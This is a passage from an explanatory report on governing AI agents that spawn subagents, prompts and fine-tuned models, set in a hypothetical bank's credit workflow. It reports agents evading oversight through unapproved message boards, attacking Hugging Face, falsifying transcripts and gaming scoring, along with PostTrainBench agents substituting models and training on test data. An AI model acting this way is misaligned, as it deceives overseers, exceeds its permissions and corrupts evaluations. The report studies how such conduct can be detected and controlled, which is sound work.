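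For this to work, the sensitivity level has to pass up from the first subagent to the credit agent and then down to the second. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a subagent should pass at least this level to its parent, but they describe the wider question of what information it should pass as unsolved. In their own example, a bank's advisory and trading sides must not share certain information. If an adviser's agent has read about a pending deal and delegates work to a trading agent, a violation can arise between them that neither agent's history would show.

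Muruaga tested a simpler rule that forbids certain pairs of actions anywhere in the same session, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside. The test used 544 cases from a public benchmark in which planted text directs an agent to steal data. Every attempt succeeded when there were no rules, and the full set of forbidden pairs stopped them all. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of attempts succeeded.

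The rule can also block harmless actions. It would stop the credit agent from emailing the finished report to an outside lawyer after any subagent had opened a customer record, even if the report contained nothing from that record. In a separate test, an agent completed 68.8% of simulated banking tasks without Muruaga's full set of controls, 58.8% with the controls and a simulated person approving some actions, and 50.0% when the system refused those actions instead.

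If two subagents act at the same instant, each check may run before the other action appears in the history, so the engine has to check actions one at a time. Muruaga's rule also resets with each session, so it would allow one subagent to note the director's debts in its memory file on Monday and another to email them on Tuesday.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between context and control in choosing where to place the check. A check close to the model can take account of the task and the other subagents, but an agent may find a way around it. A check at the bank's email server is much harder to avoid, but the server may have no information beyond a valid request from a known account. They recommend using several layers, and name limits on what agents can combine as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

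### Actions nobody foresaw

Critics object that rules catch only the actions somebody thought of. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the organisation must decide which actions are high-risk and that the design does nothing about the rest. The 39.9% in Muruaga's test came from forgetting one pair.

Supporters of this view reply that a bank has less to foresee when it governs actions than when it judges every component. An agent can word a harmful prompt in endless ways, but money or data can leave the bank in far fewer. Muruaga needed between three and nine forbidden pairs in each area tested, plus at most eight longer sequences, because the number depends on the outcomes to prevent, not on how many tools the agent has. A bank can also refuse any action that no rule allows. Forgetting to allow an action then blocks some useful work, though forgetting to forbid a combination of allowed actions can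 still cause a leak.

This reply is weaker for programs that agents write. Kaptein and colleagues note that an engine may treat running a script as one step, whatever the script does. The parser in the credit case could open its own network connection, and a policy on emails wouldn't apply. The bank can run such programs in a sandbox, a closed environment they can reach out of only through the checks. Sandboxing is a sensible requirement for any agent that writes code, and the case for this view largely fails without it.

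### Harm through permitted outputs

A more serious objection, at least for a lender, is that a bad component can do damage without taking any forbidden action. If the footnote classifier labels a guarantee as harmless, it has returned "no", one of the two answers the bank allows. If a subagent notes in its memory that pension footnotes are safe to skip, it has edited a file it is allowed to edit. The bank can then lend too much on the basis of a report that passed every check on dates, ratios and approvals.

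In Muruaga's results, about 60% of the benchmark attacks that aimed to cause direct harm still succeeded under the full rules, because they needed only one action and the agent had the right to take it. Muruaga's design doesn't address whether a permitted action is the right one. Narrowing an agent's access can even make a report worse. In Tallam's example, an agent can't open a restricted memo about a company's possible liabilities, so an analyst may receive a summary that appears complete but leaves out the memo.

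Supporters can answer that the conditions needn't be limited to the action itself. Before releasing a credit report, the hub could require a signed statement from a testing service that this exact classifier had passed on the 600 test footnotes. It could also require a list of every source that a subagent had tried and failed to open. Both would help, but the first brings back component testing, enforced by the hub at release, and most prompts have no equivalent test. A signature also proves only that the service made the statement, not that the statement is true. The loan officer's approval is also a condition, but it helps only if the officer reads carefully enough to notice what is missing.

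### Finding the component to withdraw

Suppose the bank discovers the missed guarantee a year later. The action log shows which agent released the report, what evidence the hub accepted and who approved it, but not whether the classifier, a prompt or a memory note caused the omission. The bank therefore doesn't know what to withdraw or which other reports to recheck.

More detailed logs would narrow the search. Prakash's tokens record each delegation and its purpose, and an agent can add a final block that identifies its result. Tallam wants systems to trace results back through every agent to the original data, so that an organisation can find everything that depends on a source it shouldn't have used. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security problem in a subagent should trigger a new review of what its parent is doing, which revoking the subagent's token alone wouldn't do.

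But a token appears in the logs only when an agent presents it. The classifier runs as a local program on text that the agent already has, so it may never make a request that the hub or the policy engine can log. To include the classifier in the record, the harness would have to save an identifier for every model, prompt and memory file behind each report. Software can do this without delaying the agent or asking anyone for approval, but the result is a list of components, which this view was supposed to make unnecessary.

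## The view that people must limit and authorise what agents create

Unlike checks on actions, limits on creation don't require people to foresee what will go wrong. If people can keep track of only a few agents, an organisation could run only a few. It could also let people decide when an agent may create something that lasts.

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms of agents should be outlawed. Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on agents, doesn't oppose them in general, but thinks they need a person in the loop and that this is possible only with "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. With more than that, Davenport says, no person or group could keep track of what the agents are doing.

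Davenport's best-known example is an OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need almost five working weeks to review them all. The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the number of agents. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* agents, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 form 719,400.

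Davenport gives ten as an estimate and cites no study of how many agents a person can follow. Having few agents doesn't guarantee safety, since a single agent deleted PocketOS's database. In the OpenAI test, better barriers between the agents might have prevented the attack however many there were. But the barriers failed, and with nine agents there would have been far fewer attackers and far less for people to notice.

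Davenport also draws on a Google DeepMind paper about swarms, which stresses the importance of being able to monitor them. The DeepMind researchers hope that agents will monitor each other but admit that this is an unsolved problem. Davenport would rely on people instead, so the number of agents has to be small. The argument for such a low limit therefore weakens if AI monitors become reliable.

The British government has a related worry about AI that builds AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns that AI development could soon involve "little or no human at all", and that AI could then improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute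 finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under it, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage the risks. None of these aims would cap the number of agents or stop an AI from training another. The institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting.

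### Limits on number and depth

The number of subagents is the easiest thing to limit, because the harness starts each one and can refuse. A limit per agent isn't enough if subagents can start their own. If each agent may start *b* subagents and the chain may be *d* layers deep, the largest possible number of subagents is

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

Claude Code allows three layers of subagents. If each agent can create two subagents, the total could reach 14, and if each can create twenty, it could reach 8,420. A limit on the whole tree, such as Claude Code's cap on how many subagents run at once, avoids this multiplication.

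Anthropic's sample code in *Build an orchestration mode* sets limits of this kind. It allows ten subagents at once, 200 subtasks in total and 15 turns per subagent, where a turn is one response from the model. Ten is close to Davenport's figure, but the subagents could still take 3,000 turns between them, which is a lot for one person to follow.

Suppose a bank lets nine agents run at a time, including the credit agent itself. The twenty subagents would then run in three batches. The report would take longer, but the loan officer would still have twenty subagents to review. Only a limit on the total would reduce that number. If the bank allowed eight subagents in total, the credit agent would have to give each one several investigations. The officer might have time to read eight transcripts, though each would be longer.

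### Limits on kinds of component

An organisation could instead let agents make some kinds of component and reserve others for people. The obvious line is between prompts and models. A loan officer can read a prompt, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Colleagues may also copy a fine-tuned model and use it for purposes its creator never considered, whereas a task prompt is used once. Under this rule, the credit agent could write its twenty prompts, but a person would have to train the footnote classifier.

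To enforce the rule, a bank could deny its agents access to the specialised chips that training usually needs. That would stop most fine-tuning of language models with billions of weights, but an agent could still train a simple statistical classifier in seconds on an ordinary computer. The bank would therefore also have to control which programs its agents can run.

The line also fits the risk poorly, because rewriting a prompt can matter as much as retraining a model, as GEPA showed. The loan officer could at least read the new prompt and notice an instruction to ignore guarantees. Memory files are harder to place, because they are readable text but can affect reports for years. A bank that bans new models because they last would have a good reason to restrict memory files too.

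### Who signs for a new model

A bank could also let agents train models but require a named person to authorise each one. At a thousand credit reports a year, somebody would have to sign for about four classifiers every working day. They could easily sign that many, but would find it hard to test each one properly first. The person authorising a model can know more about it at a company that develops a few very large models and has months to examine each.

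Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most advanced models, in September 2023. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. The policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains can be met in two ways. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration is likely.

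On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the company's earlier assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

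A rule that requires people to step in at a threshold depends on their noticing in time that it has been reached. Anthropic has acknowledged in its filings that it once did not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

According to Zinner, the policy's plans for this stage are mostly monitoring, security and testing. Anthropic aims to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. None of these plans prevents an agent from training a model or requires a person to approve each model an agent trains.

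Anthropic does involve people in other parts of the process. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a process for reviewing models before the company deploys them internally. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust some power over how the company assesses risk, but a fine-tuning job started by an agent is a much smaller matter than anything in a company-wide risk report.

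Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

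This does restrict AI-run training, but only narrowly, because it applies to the newest model and agents that run on older models can carry on. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait before each would add 12 weeks in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

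### Who answers in law for a model an agent fine-tunes

An agent has no legal personality, so a person or company has to be responsible for the models the agent makes. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, including documenting the model and complying with copyright law. If a bank's agent fine-tunes a model that another company developed, it isn't obvious whether the bank or the original developer is the provider of the new model.

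Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, a business that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats this as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the business doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (broadly, the most advanced ones) and a third of 10²³ for others.

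A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes about

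6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations

The table compares this with three possible thresholds. The first assumes that the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens.

| Threshold for a model with 70 billion weights | Operations | Fine-tuning tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's training computation | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8 trillion |
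| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 80 billion |

A billion tokens falls far short of all three thresholds. It is about 8,000 times too little for the systemic-risk threshold, and a thousand such runs would total only an eighth of it. The bank therefore doesn't become a provider. The original developer still has duties for the original model but had no part in the agent's change, so under the rule nobody has a provider's duties for that change.

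A small amount of computation can change a model a great deal. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a ten-hour run in PostTrainBench used at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is around a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the table, but it was enough for one agent to produce a version of a model that beat Google's own version at function calling.

The bank is still responsible for how it uses the model, under banking law, its contracts and the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, where those apply. The footnote classifier probably isn't a general-purpose model, because it can only output yes or no. The European Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

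Responsibility is clearer when an AI company modifies its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the one-third rule applies only to other businesses that modify a model. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation the fine-tuning uses. If Anthropic's agents fine-tune Claude, Anthropic remains the provider.

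The rule appears unchanged since July 2025. The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act and aren't binding law, but since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, so it can now act on that reading.

### Lost capability and rivals without limits

Strict limits would make agents less useful. Mollick had expected people to manage agents much as they manage staff, by deciding how to divide the work and organise the team. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says this was wrong and that AI can learn to organise the work itself. A limit of nine agents would prevent an agent from choosing a larger team, even when that team would do better. Davenport's own examples include a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics.

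Requiring people to authorise new models would hinder the credit agent more than capping the number of subagents. It could work within a cap by running its subagents in batches, but validating a model takes much longer than producing the report.

Limits also put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage. A bank that waits for a signature competes with banks that don't, which may be why Davenport wants a law. National law could bind every bank in a country, but AI companies also have rivals abroad. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the same rivalry probably makes an international agreement necessary, because making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research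 and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and would resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

The rivalry argument seems weaker for a bank's own agents. Finishing a credit report a day sooner may win some business, but a bank that lends too much because of a bad report loses money, and its rivals don't share that loss.

### The same work in one agent

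A limit on the number of agents is also easy to get around, because one agent can do the work of many if it runs long enough. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. OpenAI's agents run for an average of more than 45 hours a day per researcher, and two agents working around the clock could run for that long. An organisation could therefore stay well within Davenport's limit and still have far more activity than anyone can follow. A limit on total running time or on the number of actions would be harder to avoid.

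In *Building agents* (October 2026), Anthropic advises businesses to fold unnecessary subagents into the main agent. When it compared designs across several business deployments, a single agent with skills often did better than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. One company's customer-facing agent had a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed it down and made its tone inconsistent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that another customer measured roughly twice the speed after folding subagents into the main agent. Anthropic doesn't name the customers.

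The problems Anthropic describes are partly governance problems. Cornelißen lists details lost in each handover, overlapping subagents without clear owners, and teams that add rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradict each other. Each team also tests its own part, but nobody measures the overall result. A bank that removed such subagents would have fewer components to list and might get better answers, so it wouldn't have to choose between control and performance.

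This gives only limited support for a fixed cap, because a cap would apply equally to the subagents Anthropic criticises and the ones it recommends. Anthropic mainly criticises permanent subagents that people designed to match their company's departments. It still recommends subagents for parallel tasks that each need a fresh context window, and the credit agent's twenty subagents fit that description quite well.

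Merging the subagents into one agent also changes what the bank can control. Anthropic lists separate permissions as one reason to use subagents, and a single agent that does everything needs access to both customer records and email. But one history then records what the agent reads and what it emails. Kaptein and colleagues' leak policy missed the director's debts when they passed between two subagents, but with a single history it would block the email to the property valuer.

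## Whether a list of components can stay complete

Under each of the four views, a bank needs some list of components, whether it uses the list to approve them, sample them, count them or find the one that spoiled a report.

The list grows quickly once subagents can start their own subagents. If each agent starts ten others, for three layers, one request produces 1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,111 agents, including the first. If each starts five, for five layers, it produces 3,906. Each of the 3,905 subagents in that larger tree also has a prompt, which makes 7,810 agent-made components, not counting tools or models. That is more than the largest inventory in Risk.net's study.

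These totals assume that every branch is full, but most requests won't need that. The credit agent starts only twenty subagents, in a single layer. Still, Claude Code's default limits would allow the tree of 1,111, as long as no more than 20 subagents ran at once. At a minute per entry, a person would take more than 18 hours to list them all, so software has to do most of the listing.

Where a gap occurs also matters. Suppose the list relies on each parent agent to report the subagents it starts, and an unreported subagent's own subagents go unreported too. If one of the ten subagents in the first layer is missing, the list is 111 agents short. If parents fail to report 1% of the subagents they start, the list will be about 32 agents short on average, compared with 11 if each omission affected only one agent.

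### Declaration, registration and discovery

The simplest way to build a list is declaration, where whoever creates a component adds it. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, released a registry for agents, tools and skills to all customers on 31 August. People can enter a component by hand or by giving its web address, and the organisation can require approval. Declaration captures information that software can't easily work out, such as a component's purpose and who should answer for it. But people forget to add components, and an approval step gives them a reason to leave some off the list.

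The bank can instruct an agent to register every component it creates, but the agent may fail to do so or describe the component wrongly. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, the registry checks each agent's record against the format of A2A, a common standard for describing and connecting agents. This check can find a missing field but not a false description.

With automatic registration, the harness or the platform that hosts the agent adds each component to the list when the component starts, so the creator doesn't need to cooperate. In Claude Code, this can cover even general-purpose subagents that nobody defined. Anthropic also lets developers switch off the built-in types, and the harness then won't start a subagent without a named type.

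A component's name identifies it only roughly. Anthropic's sample code creates a subagent called "security-reviewer" whose prompt and model depend on how strict the review should be, so two entries with that name may refer to quite different subagents. A useful entry has to include the full prompt and the model, especially if the definition existed only for one session.

This method misses anything that starts outside the harness. An agent with a command line could write a script that sends twenty prompts directly to a model provider. The harness would record one command, and the list would contain none of the prompts.

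Hosting platforms have a similar limit. Google Cloud automatically registers agents that customers deploy on its agent service, and updates the entries when the agents change. Customers who run an agent on Google's general service for hosting software have to add a label that marks it as an agent. If they host it elsewhere, they have to register it by hand. Entries may also contain very little. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, the registry can't automatically record the address, identity or skills of agents that don't use A2A.

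Discovery means searching for components that nobody registered. AWS's registry can search all of an organisation's AWS accounts. According to AWS, the search finds two types of resource: runtimes, which host agents, and gateways, which connect agents to tools. A subagent that starts and finishes inside a runtime is neither, so the search doesn't add it to the registry.

Security software can also search employees' computers for agents. Microsoft (2026) announced such a search for Windows in May, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Microsoft planned to add others, including Claude Code. Such a scanner has to recognise each product, and it might show that the loan officer has Claude Code installed without showing what Claude Code created last Tuesday.

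Agents are hard to find by searching network traffic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and found that only seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that others can use to recognise their traffic. Six send traffic that looks much like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from, but the signature identifies the product and not a particular subagent.

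A search of login accounts misses any subagent that uses its parent's account. Bills can reveal an agent that nobody mentioned, because somebody will eventually ask what the bank is paying for, but one charge from a model provider may cover thousands of subagents. Few people would notice PostTrainBench's $30 chip rental on a large bank's bill, and a small classifier trained on an office computer wouldn't appear on the bill.

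Snapshot searches also miss most short-lived components. An hourly scan has about a 1% chance of catching a subagent that runs for forty seconds.

### Short-lived subagents in commercial registries

Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that Microsoft has hundreds of thousands of agents and is using its own Agent 365 product to list them and identify their owners. Microsoft describes the product's registry as a unified inventory of all the agents in an organisation, including other companies' agents. However, organisations have to register the blueprints they use to create agents' accounts, and some older blueprints may not appear until they do.

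Microsoft describes a design for short-lived subagents in which a main agent creates a temporary identity for a task and deletes it when the session ends. This limits how long an attacker could misuse the identity, but an investigator who looks it up a month later won't find it among the current identities. Creating the identity also adds an unpredictable delay.

Microsoft advises against giving each copy of the same agent its own identity, and considers a separate identity for every meeting or document impractical at high volume. It recommends that copies share an identity and that the application track individual sessions. A bank that followed this advice would have one identity for its lawsuit researcher, whether the credit agent had started one copy or a thousand.

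Elsewhere, Microsoft tells organisations to give each agent instance a unique identity to make actions easier to trace. The two pieces of advice are compatible if an "instance" is a lasting agent with its own role, which is probably what Microsoft means. Still, a bank that read only one of them could end up with a very different list from a bank that read only the other.

For practical reasons, a list can also accumulate agents that no longer exist and omit some that do. Microsoft limits other companies' management platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint when they act without a signed-in user, so the tree of 1,111 agents would need at least five blueprints. Microsoft's own platforms are exempt. Requests to create identities in quick succession sometimes fail, and the software has to retry them. When an organisation deletes an agent's identity, any attached user account remains, unable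 to log in but not marked as disabled or deleted.

Listing blueprints has one clear advantage over listing individual agents. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint shuts down every agent created from it, so a bank could stop a faulty kind of agent without finding each copy. The bank would still need records of the copies to work out which credit reports they had contributed to.

### How much goes unlisted

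There are few public figures on unlisted agents, and an organisation can't count agents it hasn't found. Deloitte's survey found that some banks had large gaps even in their lists of ordinary models.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, still the latest edition, gives some idea of how little is public even about well-known products. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 products from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 fields had no public information. When the researchers asked the 30 developers to check the entries, only four sent substantive comments.

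Twelve of the products offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. An organisation that relies on one of them would struggle to build a list of components from the product's own records. The index can't fill that gap, because it lists only whole products. Claude Code has one entry, however many subagents it starts. The index also excludes products that companies use only internally.

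### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI was better placed than most organisations to list its agents, because it had launched them itself. It still missed what roughly 1,200 of them were doing together during the cybersecurity test that Davenport uses as an example.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents assigned them looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. In the process they noticed signs of other agents, and one set up the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

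The agents soon formed a hierarchy. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board was running low on computing budget and passed its work to a successor that had more. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that led back to the successor. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack.

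A complete list of agents would not have revealed the hierarchy. It would have contained tens of thousands of accurate entries, each with a model, a task and a start time, but nothing to connect the 1,200 agents involved, which made up at most 6% of the total. A record of which agent had started which wouldn't have helped either, because the hierarchy came from messages between agents that were supposed to have no contact.

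*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a fuller record, with an entry for each time one agent hands work to another. This would suit the credit agent, whose handovers go through the harness. It would probably have missed the OpenAI agents' assignments, which went through a channel nobody had approved. To notice a group like that, an organisation has to monitor the systems its agents share and look for activity that their tasks don't explain. Researchers told METR that the models involved in the OpenAI case had been setting up unauthorised boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

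Outsiders had even less information. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The AI Agent Index would have excluded it.

METR's investigators also measured how complete such records are, which is rarely done. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for agents that had used the board returned 1,196, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. To see what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one.

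The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many had parts missing. Some agents had also communicated outside the board. More than 7% of the transcripts included entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification. So a month after the attack, with OpenAI's help, the investigators still had a slightly incomplete record. They did very well by the standards of most organisations, but they knew what they were looking for.

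A bank could borrow their method by picking 100 findings at random from its credit reports and trying to trace each one to a component on its list. Any finding it couldn't trace would point to a gap in the list. Even if it traced all 100, up to about 3% of all findings could still come from unlisted components, by the rule for clean samples. The test would also miss components that caused a report to leave something out, as the footnote classifier might.

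### What software can list by itself

How complete a list can be depends largely on whether a component has to pass through software the bank controls.

| Component | What software can list automatically | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Every subagent the harness starts, with its parent | Agents that a script runs by contacting a model provider directly |
| Prompt | Every task prompt the harness passes on, and each version of a memory or instruction file it loads | Prompts inside such scripts |
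| Tool or skill | Every file saved in a folder that the software monitors | Programs an agent types straight into the command line, which appear only as commands |
| Fine-tuned model | Every model that agents train or load through a service the bank controls | A small classifier that a program trains and runs by itself |

The bank could close many of these gaps by confining agents to a sandbox where they can reach models, chips and storage only through services that log each call. Its list of subagents and task prompts could then be nearly complete, however many branches a request produced, because logging another thousand entries takes almost no extra resources.

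Lists of tools and small models would remain less reliable. A program can't easily tell a parser that other agents will reuse from a script that will never run again, and a trained classifier can look like any other data file. This is a problem for the proposal to log short-lived components and have people review the lasting ones, because software can most reliably list the components that nobody plans to review. A small classifier, which most needs testing, is among the easiest to miss.

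Even a perfect list of running agents omits the relations between them. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent that has the messaging tool also receives the names of the other named agents in the session. Two subagents can therefore exchange findings without involving their parent. Their messages appear in their transcripts but not in a list of agents and their parents.

Agents can also affect each other without running at the same time. Suppose a subagent writes the mistaken note about pension footnotes in a shared memory file in June, and another follows it in September. A list of the agents running in September won't include the one that wrote the note. To connect the two agents, the bank has to record which agent wrote each version of the file and which agents later read it.

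Copies cause a similar problem. A colleague might copy the footnote classifier to another team's folder, or send it to a subsidiary with its own systems. The bank's list still shows only one classifier, and if the bank withdraws it, the subsidiary will go on using its copy.

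## Whether origin can be traced, and what it tells you

Suppose the subsidiary's copy of the footnote classifier starts to miss guarantees. An investigator would want to know its provenance: which model it started from, where its training data came from and which agent trained it. With accurate answers, the investigator could find other components that share the source of the fault. Validators may also try to use a classifier's origins to predict its behavior. That works only if components with similar origins behave alike, and the evidence on this is mixed.

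### The record for one trained model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for provenance records in 2013. The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a training run. An agent, in W3C's sense, is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the loan officer and the bank as well as AI agents.

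Suppose the credit agent starts a subagent to train the classifier. The subagent finds too few examples of hidden debt, so it has another language model write 500 invented footnotes. The record then consists of these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Training run (activity) | produced | Footnote classifier (entity) |
| Training run | used | Base weights, training script, 2,400 footnotes labelled by analysts, 500 invented footnotes (entities) |
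| Data-writing model (agent) | wrote | The 500 invented footnotes |
| Training subagent (agent) | wrote | The training script |
| Training subagent | carried out | The training run |
| Credit agent (agent) | wrote | The subagent's task prompt (entity) |
| Training subagent | followed | The task prompt |
| Training subagent | acted for | The credit agent, its parent |
| Credit agent | acted for | The loan officer |

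Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where content came from. In this case, the authority traces back to the loan officer, who does not know about the invented footnotes. Their content came from a model that may belong to a different company. A bank that recorded only the delegation would know whom to hold responsible but not which data to check.

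Software can record many of these links automatically. A training service that the bank controls can log which files it loaded and which weights it saved. But the bank will have a log of how the subagent obtained the 500 footnotes only if the subagent called the data-writing model through another service that keeps one. Otherwise, the bank has only the subagent's own report. W3C's model lets a record include its own provenance, so a reviewer can separate what the service logged from what the subagent reported.

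The record also cannot go back indefinitely. The model that wrote the data was itself trained on data, some of which other models probably wrote, and its vendor may not disclose any of that data.

### Signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model, software computes a hash of each model file, and that hash changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The software then lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key, using the same kind of signature as Biscuit tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for this in April 2025.

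A valid signature proves that the key holder vouched for exactly these files. The subsidiary could use one to confirm that its copy of the classifier is the one the bank approved. The signature doesn't prove what data went into the model, whether anyone tested it or whether it works. The base model's signature also doesn't carry over to the classifier, because fine-tuning produces new files.

If the training subagent holds the signing key, it can sign a model with a false description, and the signature will still be valid. It is better for the training service to hold the key and sign a statement of which files it loaded and what it produced. That statement would support several links in the table, but it would identify the file of invented footnotes only by its name and hash.

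Signatures help even less with text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that checking a tool's signature and keeping it at a fixed version guards against malicious code in the tool, but not against instructions hidden in the content it returns. A connector to a code-sharing site can pass every check and still load a file containing malicious instructions into the agent's context. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the bank has approved it.

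A bill of materials lists what went into a piece of software. Companies use it to find affected products when a shared component turns out to be faulty. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, including their datasets and the models they were derived from. If the bank learned that a base model tends to overlook guarantees, it could search its bills of materials for everything built on that model. This is probably the best reason to keep them, but they are accurate only if the person or software filling them in records the right information.

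### Agents that misreport what they used

PostTrainBench, the test in which agents post-train small models, shows how a creator's account of a model's origin can be wrong. After repeatedly failing to fine-tune a Qwen base model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the version that Qwen's developer had already tuned. The submitted folder looked like the result of training, although the agent admitted the substitution in a note in its script.

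Other agents trained on the test itself. MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model, loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was overfitting. Some agents copied test questions into their scripts and called them "synthetic" examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the names of copied programming functions but kept their logic, descriptions and test cases.

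An agent can also be wrong without trying to deceive anyone. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file labelled "train" that contained the questions for the function-calling test. Claude Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that included problems derived from a programming test. A provenance record would have listed the correct name of each file and still misled a reviewer.

Rank and colleagues found such cases by having an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex judge the code from each run. In their extended evaluation, the judge flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others. The judge's task was also easier than a bank's might be, because the researchers had kept the scripts and several agents had described their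 own cheating in code comments.

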